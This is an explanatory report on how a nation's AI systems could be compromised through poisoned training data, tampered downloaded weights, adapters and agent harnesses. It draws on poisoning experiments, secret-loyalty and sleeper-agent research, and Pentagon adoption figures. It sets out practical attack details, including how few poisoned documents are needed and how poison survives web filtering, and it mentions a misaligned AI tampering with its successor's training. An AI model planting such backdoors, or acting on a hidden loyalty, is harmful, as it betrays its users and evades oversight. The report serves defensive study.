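# Undetected backdoors and supply-chain compromise in a nation's own AI systems

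## What would it mean for a nation's AI to be compromised?

A compromised AI system is one that someone has secretly altered to serve a purpose its owner did not choose. The alteration may make the system worse at its job, or it may leave the system working well nearly all the time but serving someone else's purpose at critical moments. The second kind is more dangerous to a state that uses AI to sort intelligence, write software and speed up military targeting, because good everyday performance does not rule it out.

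Security specialists divide the protection of any computer system into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with anything) and availability (the system runs when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies these categories to AI. A spy who copies a model breaches confidentiality, but the owner's model still works as before. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until it goes down damages availability, and everyone notices. Integrity fails when the model, its training data or the machinery around it is no longer what the owner thinks it is. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity neglected compared with the other two. Companies have a reason to prevent outages because they lose money from them, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for preventing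 theft, but they know of no equivalent for tampering.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so if an intruder changes them, a reviewer can in principle find the altered line and read what it does. An AI model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training to fit examples. No programmer writes a rule for how the model should treat a question about Taiwan or a request for computer code, and no single number holds such a rule.

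Malicious examples slipped into the training data change a model's numerical weights in the same way legitimate examples do, so a security tool that scans for suspicious code has nothing to flag. The change must still exist somewhere in the weights, and specialists who study a model's internal workings may be able to find it, but not by simply reading through the file.

### From raw data to daily use

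Developers train a model on a huge collection of text and code, most of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can put material where a developer may collect it. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. An outsider who does this needs no access to the company but has little control over the result, because the developer's filters may discard the material or the model may learn nothing useful from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, though they also cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model.

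In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Outsiders can influence this stage only through the data. An employee with the right access could tamper directly with the data, the filters or the training software. An auditor would struggle to check the weights during this stage because they change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

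Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. It includes safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. Most of the training examples are private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, although outside data suppliers and user feedback give outsiders limited ways in. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this material less carefully than web data because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff. They give no measurements, but they rightly note that an insider can study the filters before trying to get past them.

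The finished model is a file, and somebody could swap it for a doctored copy on its way to the customer. Developers can catch a swap by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with one they recorded earlier, but this helps only if the earlier version was clean. Many more people handle open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Volunteers and companies retrain them, compress them, or publish adapters, small add-on files of weights that change how a larger model behaves. The public library Hugging Face hosted more than 2.5 million models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence institute RUSI. Beykou is concerned that buyers of AI products see little or nothing of the datasets, weights and update services underneath. Together with chips, cloud computing and shared software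 libraries, these make up the AI supply chain.

Once a government deploys the model, it runs inside other software, called a harness, that supplies instructions, documents and stored memories, holds passwords, and carries out the actions the model requests. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats each of these parts as a place that could contain an implant, meaning anything secretly planted in an AI system to serve someone other than its owner. A model that was clean when it arrived can pick up a hidden rule months later from a poisoned memory store, without any change to its weights.

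### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Sabotage is tampering that makes an AI system weaker or less reliable. A saboteur might make a rival's research model slightly worse at reasoning, or make it waste computing time. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch most sabotage. They also thought states were unlikely to invest in it while AI mattered little to weapons, but that is less reassuring now that the US military uses AI in targeting.

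Subversion is tampering that makes the system work for the attacker. Its simplest form is a constant slant, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party's position no matter who asks. Because the slant is always present, testers can find it by asking many political questions. Removing it from a trained model is harder, and testers may disagree about what a neutral answer looks like.

A backdoor is an implant that stays inactive until a particular input or situation, its trigger, appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous drone that performs normally until its camera detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage the target. They also describe a coding assistant that writes sound software except when it detects that the project belongs to the US government. Testers who never reproduce the trigger see only the good behaviour.

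Secret loyalty is the most extreme form of compromise, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. An adviser with such a loyalty might play down a rival's naval strength in one briefing and recommend a vulnerable supplier in another, even though nobody specified either act beforehand. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum, according to how wide a range of circumstances produces the harmful behaviour. They built what they describe as the first test models with *narrow* secret loyalties, which favour a chosen person only under limited conditions.

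The general kind is more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but might gain both in the near future. Models have become far more capable since then, so a government should not rely much on the claim that they lack these traits.

### Who might do it

The possible attackers differ in their goals and in how much access they can get to the AI system. The table follows Banerjee and Aarne's account, with executives listed separately from other insiders.

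| Attacker | Motive | Access | Restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Military advantage, espionage, damage to infrastructure | Hacking, recruited staff, suppliers, public data | Diplomatic cost and retaliation |
| Recruited or aggrieved insider | Foreign recruitment, ideology, grievance | Training data and machines | Prosecution, limits of one person's role |
| Company executive | Personal power or influence over policy | Authority to override security controls | Weaker internal checks than for other staff |
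| Terrorist group | Political aims, survival against military operations | Mostly public data | Little money or skill, retaliation |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that its developers did not intend | Whatever its developers let it touch | Monitoring, retraining, shutdown |

Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states the most likely attackers. They think insiders and terrorists are moderately likely to try, but that terrorists are less likely to succeed. They largely leave out criminal gangs because ransomware pays better. They base these judgements on incentives and on past attacks on nuclear and industrial equipment, not on a count of attempts against AI.

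The categories of attacker overlap, because a foreign service that wants to reach post-training data will often look for an employee to recruit. Other attackers must get around a company's controls, but a chief executive may be able to order an exception and give a plausible business reason. Buying from a domestic company therefore rules out only some of these attackers. A misaligned AI could also compromise a system without a human attacker. AI companies already use models to write code, and a model with unintended goals could tamper with its successor's training if nobody prevented it.

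### Accidents, tricks and implants

Harmful behavior by a government's AI model does not prove that someone tampered with the model. A coding model may write insecure programs simply because it learned from many insecure programs. A model that no one has tampered with may also obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The instruction comes from outside the model during use and normally disappears when the session ends, unless the system copies it into memory.

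Matsuoka distinguishes a backdoor in the weights and this sort of trickery from other problems often confused with them: a rule planted in stored memory, a doctored plug-in, ordinary malware packaged with a model's files, and a hosted service that keeps what its users type. Any of them could put the same confidential file in the wrong hands, but they need different repairs. Replacing the model does not fix a poisoned memory store, nor does wiping the memory remove a backdoor in the weights.

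Intent is even harder to establish. Matsuoka's scale for grading evidence has a separate level for released systems that show a security weakness without proof of malice. The paper also rejects national origin as evidence of a backdoor, because someone who later retrains a model, an adapter author or a compromised download service can insert one into a model from any country. A defence ministry may reasonably ask which governments could pressure a supplier, but the answer only shows who had an opportunity to insert a backdoor. The ministry would still need to examine the particular model to learn whether anyone did.

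### What an implant needs in order to do harm

Suppose an implant really is there. Matsuoka writes the conditions for large-scale destruction by AI agents as a chain joined by "and":

*I* ∧ *D* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *W* ∧ *U*

*I* means that a malicious rule is present, and *D* that it survives until the attacker needs it. *T* means that something activates the rule. *A* means that the system can get an action carried out, *W* that the action reaches an important target, and *U* that detection and recovery fail to contain the damage. If any of these conditions is false, the large-scale outcome does not follow. An attacker also needs a way to reach many systems, such as a shared update. The formula is a statement of logic and gives no probability, because the available experiments measure different things in different settings and their success rates cannot simply be multiplied.

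Each condition can fail by itself. Later training may erase the rule, although experimenters have built backdoors that survived safety training. The trigger may never appear. A model confined to a chat window cannot delete a database, but the same model might if it ran as an agent with administrator passwords. To steal information, a model needs access to a secret, permission to act, a route out and someone to receive the message, so a model on a sealed network cannot send anything out unaided.

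Governments should be careful not to take too much comfort from this. Matsuoka is mainly concerned with software agents, and much government AI only writes text. Matsuoka acknowledges that a chat model can still mislead its users, and in a ministry that may be harm enough. An analyst who pastes a slanted summary into a briefing gives it the authority that the model lacked. A general secret loyalty would also make *T* almost automatic, since it needs no special signal. And *U* concerns how far damage spreads and how long it lasts, so even a good recovery plan will not undo the first missile strike or retrieve the first leaked document.

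### How much governments already rely on AI

A government largely chooses how much authority to give its AI systems, and the United States has been extending that authority quickly. A senior official told a conference in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the Defense Department were using generative AI, on models built in-house, when the second Trump administration took office. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that by that month 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, and about half a million used it nearly every day. The same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher official count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two counts are inconsistent, but either one is more than half the workforce.

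The move to commercial products matters as much as the numbers. The portal first offered Google's Gemini, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the addition of ChatGPT and Grok. The department now depends on the training data, employees and suppliers of several companies. It also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Staff had already used the portal to create 100,000 agents.

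Much of this is office work, and the number of users is a poor measure of what a compromised model could reach. Palantir's Maven Smart System has far fewer users but much higher stakes. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran conflict, about 340 a day (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). That month the Pentagon also announced a trial of AI for managing the classification of military information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

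Civilian agencies rely on AI as well. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used it daily or several times a week. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 AI systems, some for patient care and others for processing benefits (Oliverio, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, 2026). At the Agriculture Department, an IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). An agency that drops human review gives its AI more authority without ever deciding that the model can be trusted with it.

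## Can a rival plant a backdoor through training data?

Training text is the part of another country's AI that a foreign intelligence service can reach most easily, because so much of it comes from the public web. Researchers have planted backdoors in small models many times by poisoning their training text. It is less clear whether a rival could do the same to a large commercial model like those behind GenAI.mil. That depends largely on how much poisoned text it would take.

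### The percentage assumption

Until 2025 researchers usually measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of it. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They tried to plant four behaviours, and could still measure three of them after turning the models into chat assistants. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, faded. The simplest behaviour, producing gibberish, lasted even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

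To poison a tenth of a percent of the training data, an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens for every trillion. Larger models also train on more text, so if an attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data, each new generation of models would be harder to poison than the last.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy control of a small share of a training dataset very cheaply. The researchers studied ten public datasets, most of them collections of captioned images. The publishers distributed lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so a stranger could buy them and put up different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. When they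 replaced just 1,000 images in a private copy of that dataset, the resulting model misidentified a chosen image 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues did not poison any public dataset. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone else had bought addresses to do so, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted checks that let users confirm that a file has not changed. The $60 figure therefore applies to captioned-image datasets as they were then, and is not an estimate of what it would cost to alter a current language model.

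### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published a direct test of the percentage assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount, extending the range down to 6 billion tokens.

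That made eight combinations of model size and data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each at random positions, and trained every version three times to allow for luck, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model without further training.

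Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to each token in a text of *N* tokens, given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had about a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming next. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text with that large a rise was visibly degraded.

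With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model. With 250, it took hold in all four sizes. Charts published by Anthropic show that perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model by the end of training, and by roughly 400 to 500 in the three larger ones. The smallest model had the least clean data to dilute the poison, yet it was, if anything, the least affected. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved almost identically.

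A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of a training set of *D* tokens is 420,000 / *D*, which shrinks as *D* grows. The last column below gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if the old assumption were right and the share had to stay the same as for the smallest model.

| Model (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep a 0.0035% share |
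|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough. At the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, the attacker would have needed about 155,000. In a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 6 million documents, while 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text. Nobody has shown that 250 would work at that scale.

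When Souly and colleagues kept the model at 600 million parameters and varied only the amount of clean text, quadrupling that text made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed for the backdoor to appear, which stayed somewhere between 150 and 250. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution, but that can't be the full explanation, because the model's size didn't change in this test.

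The researchers found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, which they planted in a half-trained public model of 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined success when they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%.

The researchers then kept training on clean data alone, for at least 1,700 more rounds of adjustment to the weights. The backdoor worked almost every time at first but slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they compared only three cases and declined to draw a rule from them. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor planted early in a long training run will survive to the end if the later text is clean.

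None of this applies to crude sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality instead of planting a specific behaviour. If ε is the poisoned share, they found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

where *C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend on the model and the stage of training. Here the share does count. For given values of *C* and *a*, a fixed pile of bad documents does less and less general damage as the training set grows. Large datasets therefore give some protection against a rival who wants to make a model stupid, but apparently much less against one who wants it to misbehave on cue.

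### From gibberish to harmful actions

A backdoor that produces gibberish is about the least useful kind a foreign service could plant, because even if it knocked out a system at a bad moment, everyone would notice. Matsuoka fairly objects that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could install a complex rule for stealing data in a frontier model. Anthropic also left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass safety rules than to make them produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

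A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a much more harmful behaviour, which was to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands.

They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. When the user's own request would naturally contain the trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command on 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When an attacker would have to slip the trigger into material the agent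 was reading, the largest agent issued it on only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The 92.7% result is alarming, but it required poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents, using the harder kind of trigger and the largest model. The agent then issued the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for a matching run at the full 0.1%. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that harmful actions need far more poison than gibberish does. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as many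 documents scored 0.8%, so results at this level are noisy.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack succeeded more often as model size increased across the range they tested. They are extrapolating from models of up to 4 billion parameters to models orders of magnitude larger. They also gave every model the same training text, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the text varied, and the results cannot show which of the two matters for a harmful action.

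Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend when they planted a preference for one company over a competitor in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the pretrained models favoured that company by about 19 to 21 percentage points more than clean models did. Ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed much of this preference, and it removed more in the larger models: 7.4 points remained at the smallest size and 2.6 at the largest. The two groups trained and tested their models differently, and learning a preference is different from learning a triggered command, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models retain every kind of poison better.

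*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on model size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Each set had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. One set taught models to answer dangerous requests, and another taught them to speak ill of a politician. The third taught a backdoor, in which the model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular date.

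Larger models generally picked up the first two behaviours more readily, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data. The trend for the backdoor was not significant (*p* = 0.129), meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 13% of the time if size made no difference. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the backdoor trend significant from the second pass onwards, but this result is not very persuasive because it depends on leaving out the one family that didn't fit the trend.

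Harmful data made up at least 0.5% of the training data in these tests, about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The largest models tested were well above 13 billion parameters, but the poison was added after pretraining, when an outsider would have trouble inserting it.

In their 250-document experiment, Souly and colleagues showed that a simple backdoor gets no harder to plant between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This is worrying because it removes the protection that scale seemed to offer, but it does not establish that frontier models are easier targets. Banerjee and Aarne go further than the results allow when they cite the experiment, together with Bowen and colleagues, as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, and suggest that a small number of samples may be enough for a model of any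 size.

### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne also report that an attack of this kind has already happened. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. If so, one person with no inside access did to a major commercial model what researchers have done only to small models in laboratory experiments.

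The blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 6 February 2025) describes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The prompt referred to Pliny's earlier jailbreaks, which Pliny had published in an online repository covering more than 25 models. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly dropped its restrictions in response, without access to the internet. The post concludes that R1 must have learned the trick from the repository during training, but the evidence it gives is thin.

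That is possible, and even quite likely in a loose sense, since developers collect a great deal of public code. But the post presents no training data, no confirmation from DeepSeek, and no comparison with a similar model trained without the repository. Its "confirmation" consists of one author's own social media posts and the fact that the prompt worked. R1 might have picked up the general idea from other people's discussions of Pliny's work, or its safety rules might have been weak enough for many prompts of this type to succeed.

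If R1 did learn from a public collection of jailbreaks, that text was available for anyone to use, and the post does not show that Pliny wrote it to alter DeepSeek's model. Training on unsuitable material is a real weakness, but it differs from a planned operation against a chosen target.

A similar claim from about the same time shows why the missing checks matter. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny also got round the restrictions on Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using text planted online months before. By Pliny's own description, the model found the text through its search tool, so this was prompt injection and the model's weights need not have changed. The two cases would look much the same to a user. A government should treat the R1 report as a plausible but unproven case of training data affecting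 a commercial model's behaviour, not as a demonstrated backdoor.

### Outsiders and insiders

A rival that knows what it wants to plant and roughly how many documents it needs must still get those documents into the training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main problem, more than the number of documents. It also argues that the attacker is at some disadvantage because the developer can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

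Graf and colleagues tried to put a number on the difficulty for one route, public comment sections on other people's websites. They sampled about 182,000 pages from a large public archive of the web and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted text into copies of those pages, without touching the live sites, and ran the copies through the kind of processing that developers use. The inserted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what survived got past the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

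0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. An individual would struggle to do that by hand, but a government that already runs propaganda sites or automated comment campaigns might manage it. The estimate is rough because many sites block automated posting, which would lower the odds, and because the researchers used one openly published set of filters, while commercial developers keep theirs private. The odds also depend heavily on where the attacker places the text. When Graf and colleagues looked at online advertisements, they found that the advertising text never reached the extracted page.

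An outsider whose text gets through still has little control over when it takes effect. Figueroa and Pliny put the usual delay between publishing text and seeing any effect at around six months. The attacker also cannot easily target one country, because developers everywhere can collect text from the open web, including those in the attacker's own country, although the attacker's side would know what to remove.

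Post-training gives an attacker much finer control, and it too requires few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. An employee who could add a modest number of examples to a company's private data might therefore plant a backdoor considerably more harmful than one that produces gibberish, even if the dataset were large.

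A rival might be able to poison fine-tuning data without recruiting an employee. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get this data from outside contractors, whom a rival could infiltrate, but say few researchers have studied how practical this would be. Zhang and colleagues are more reassuring than Banerjee and Aarne about how well companies vet the data. They describe it as heavily curated and often checked by hand, but they give no measurements either. Filtering can miss poisoned data at either stage, which is one reason to want auditable records of where the data came from.

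A foreign service must choose between a cheap operation that may achieve nothing and a more reliable one that requires recruiting someone who could be caught. The choice also limits what the service can plant. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that web text alone could create a sophisticated secret loyalty, because that may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. Hu and colleagues planted a single fixed command and left open whether a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, such as one that writes a different subtle flaw into each program, would be as durable.

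## Can a backdoor arrive inside a downloaded model?

Poisoned web text has to get past a developer's filters, and poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider. An attacker who controls the finished model that a government downloads avoids both problems. That attacker could be the company that trained the model or anyone who altered or repackaged it afterwards.

### Why governments use models they did not train

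Few ministries or defence contractors can afford to train a leading model. They can rent access to a commercial one, as the Pentagon does through GenAI.mil, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Downloading suits secret work because the documents stay on those machines. The organisation can also retrain the model for a narrow task and keep using it if the developer withdraws it.

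Hugging Face, the public model library, found another advantage of open-weight models while investigating its own break-in in July 2026. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety rules blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords in it, inside Hugging Face.

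The strongest downloadable models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 3 December. A Western agency that wants the best model it can run on its own machines must therefore consider a Chinese model or settle for a weaker one.

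A model's Chinese origin is not evidence that it contains a backdoor. Matsuoka notes that the original developer of any model has unusually broad power to plant one, because it controls the training, saved versions, testing and records. Even flawed code from DeepSeek's models may have an innocent explanation. An American name on a product does not rule out a backdoor either, because the company may have built it on Chinese weights or on an adapter by an anonymous volunteer.

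Many people download a copy of a model that someone else has changed, often to compress it. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, to about 35, which makes it much cheaper to run. Rounding changes nearly every number in the file and can change the model's behaviour in ways that tests of the original miss. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can behave well at full size and maliciously once a user compresses it.

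Other volunteers change a model's behaviour on purpose. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the developer's original, so a buyer can't tell from a difference alone whether somebody also inserted a backdoor.

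### Malware, swapped files and learned backdoors

Three quite different things can be wrong with a downloaded model, and the usual security checks deal with only two of them.

A downloaded model's files may contain ordinary malware. Some older file formats can hold code as well as weights, and the code runs as soon as someone opens the file, infecting the computer before the model is used. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends using safer formats such as safetensors and opening unfamiliar models on an isolated machine. It also cites a platform whose scan failed to detect malicious models. A safer format removes one way for malware to run, but the weights it stores can still contain a backdoor.

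*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the most complete search for such malware, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious ones, or about 1.5 per million. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, though some of the "victims" in the title may never have opened the file. The low rate is reassuring about the kinds of malware the scan could recognise, but it doesn't show how many models have learned a backdoor.

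A buyer may also receive a different file from the one they meant to get. Someone could replace the genuine file on a server or publish an imitation. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported an imitation of Privacy Filter, a small free model from OpenAI. The fake package contained malware. Its page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models within 18 hours. The page showed about 244,000 downloads, although bots had probably inflated the number.

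Cryptographic fingerprints are very good at detecting a swapped file. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to a string of 256 bits. Changing one weight produces a different string, and the chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But the buyer needs a fingerprint from a source the attacker does not control. Anyone who checked the false Privacy Filter against a fingerprint on the impostor's page would have found a match. A digital signature helps by tying the fingerprint to a named publisher.

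The remaining possibility is a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, which is why a malware scanner misses it. If the developer trained the backdoor into the model, the signature will also be valid, because it shows that the developer released that file.

| Problem | Malware scan | Fingerprint or signature |
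|---|---|---|
| Malware in the model's files | Often catches it | Catches it only if someone added it after the publisher signed |
| Genuine file swapped for another | Catches it only if the new file contains malware | Catches it if the buyer has a trustworthy reference |
| Backdoor in the weights | Does not catch it | Catches it only if someone added it after the publisher signed |

Specialised scanners that examine a model's weights or behaviour try to fill the gap in the last row, with mixed results.

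### Edited weights, poisoned agents and adapters

In November 2026 Microsoft published two pieces of research on how a backdoor could enter an agent's weights after the original developer had finished with them. One of them, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, which are small units in the network that respond to particular patterns, could put a hidden backdoor in a capable agent model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has about 459,000 neurons in the layers that do much of its processing, so ten would be about 0.002% of them.

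*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a technique that makes an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, without retraining the model. An attacker who can alter the model file therefore doesn't need a poisoned dataset or the computing power to train on one. Microsoft's researchers had not seen anyone use the technique outside the laboratory, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026).

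Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could identify the unusual edits. If the altered file is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, comparing ordinary file hashes would expose the change with much less effort. Detection is harder when someone has legitimately retrained or compressed the model, because nearly every weight has changed and a handful of malicious edits would be hidden among the legitimate ones.

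Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described attacks on post-training in *Trained to betray*. They work for Microsoft's security research group and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. They explain how an attacker can hijack a coding agent if a company trains it on a poisoned dataset or starts from a poisoned checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that someone else has trained. Either can lead to remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine.

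Hu and colleagues produced similar harm through pretraining, but they needed a lot of poisoned text. Post-training uses far less data, so a contractor that builds an agent from public datasets and checkpoints may expose itself to a more practical attack than any an outsider could carry out against the original developer.

Adapters pose a similar problem in a much smaller file. The usual kind is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights. If *W* is one such table, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapter leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

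*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is small. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the original table holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter's two tables hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. An agency can keep one large model and switch between small adapters for translation, legal work and coding.

The agency could confirm that the large model's fingerprint matches exactly and still run a compromised system, because the fingerprint covers only *W* and the behaviour comes from *W*′. Each adapter needs its own check. People also publish models with an adapter already merged in, which leaves the buyer with one full-size file and no separate adapter to inspect.

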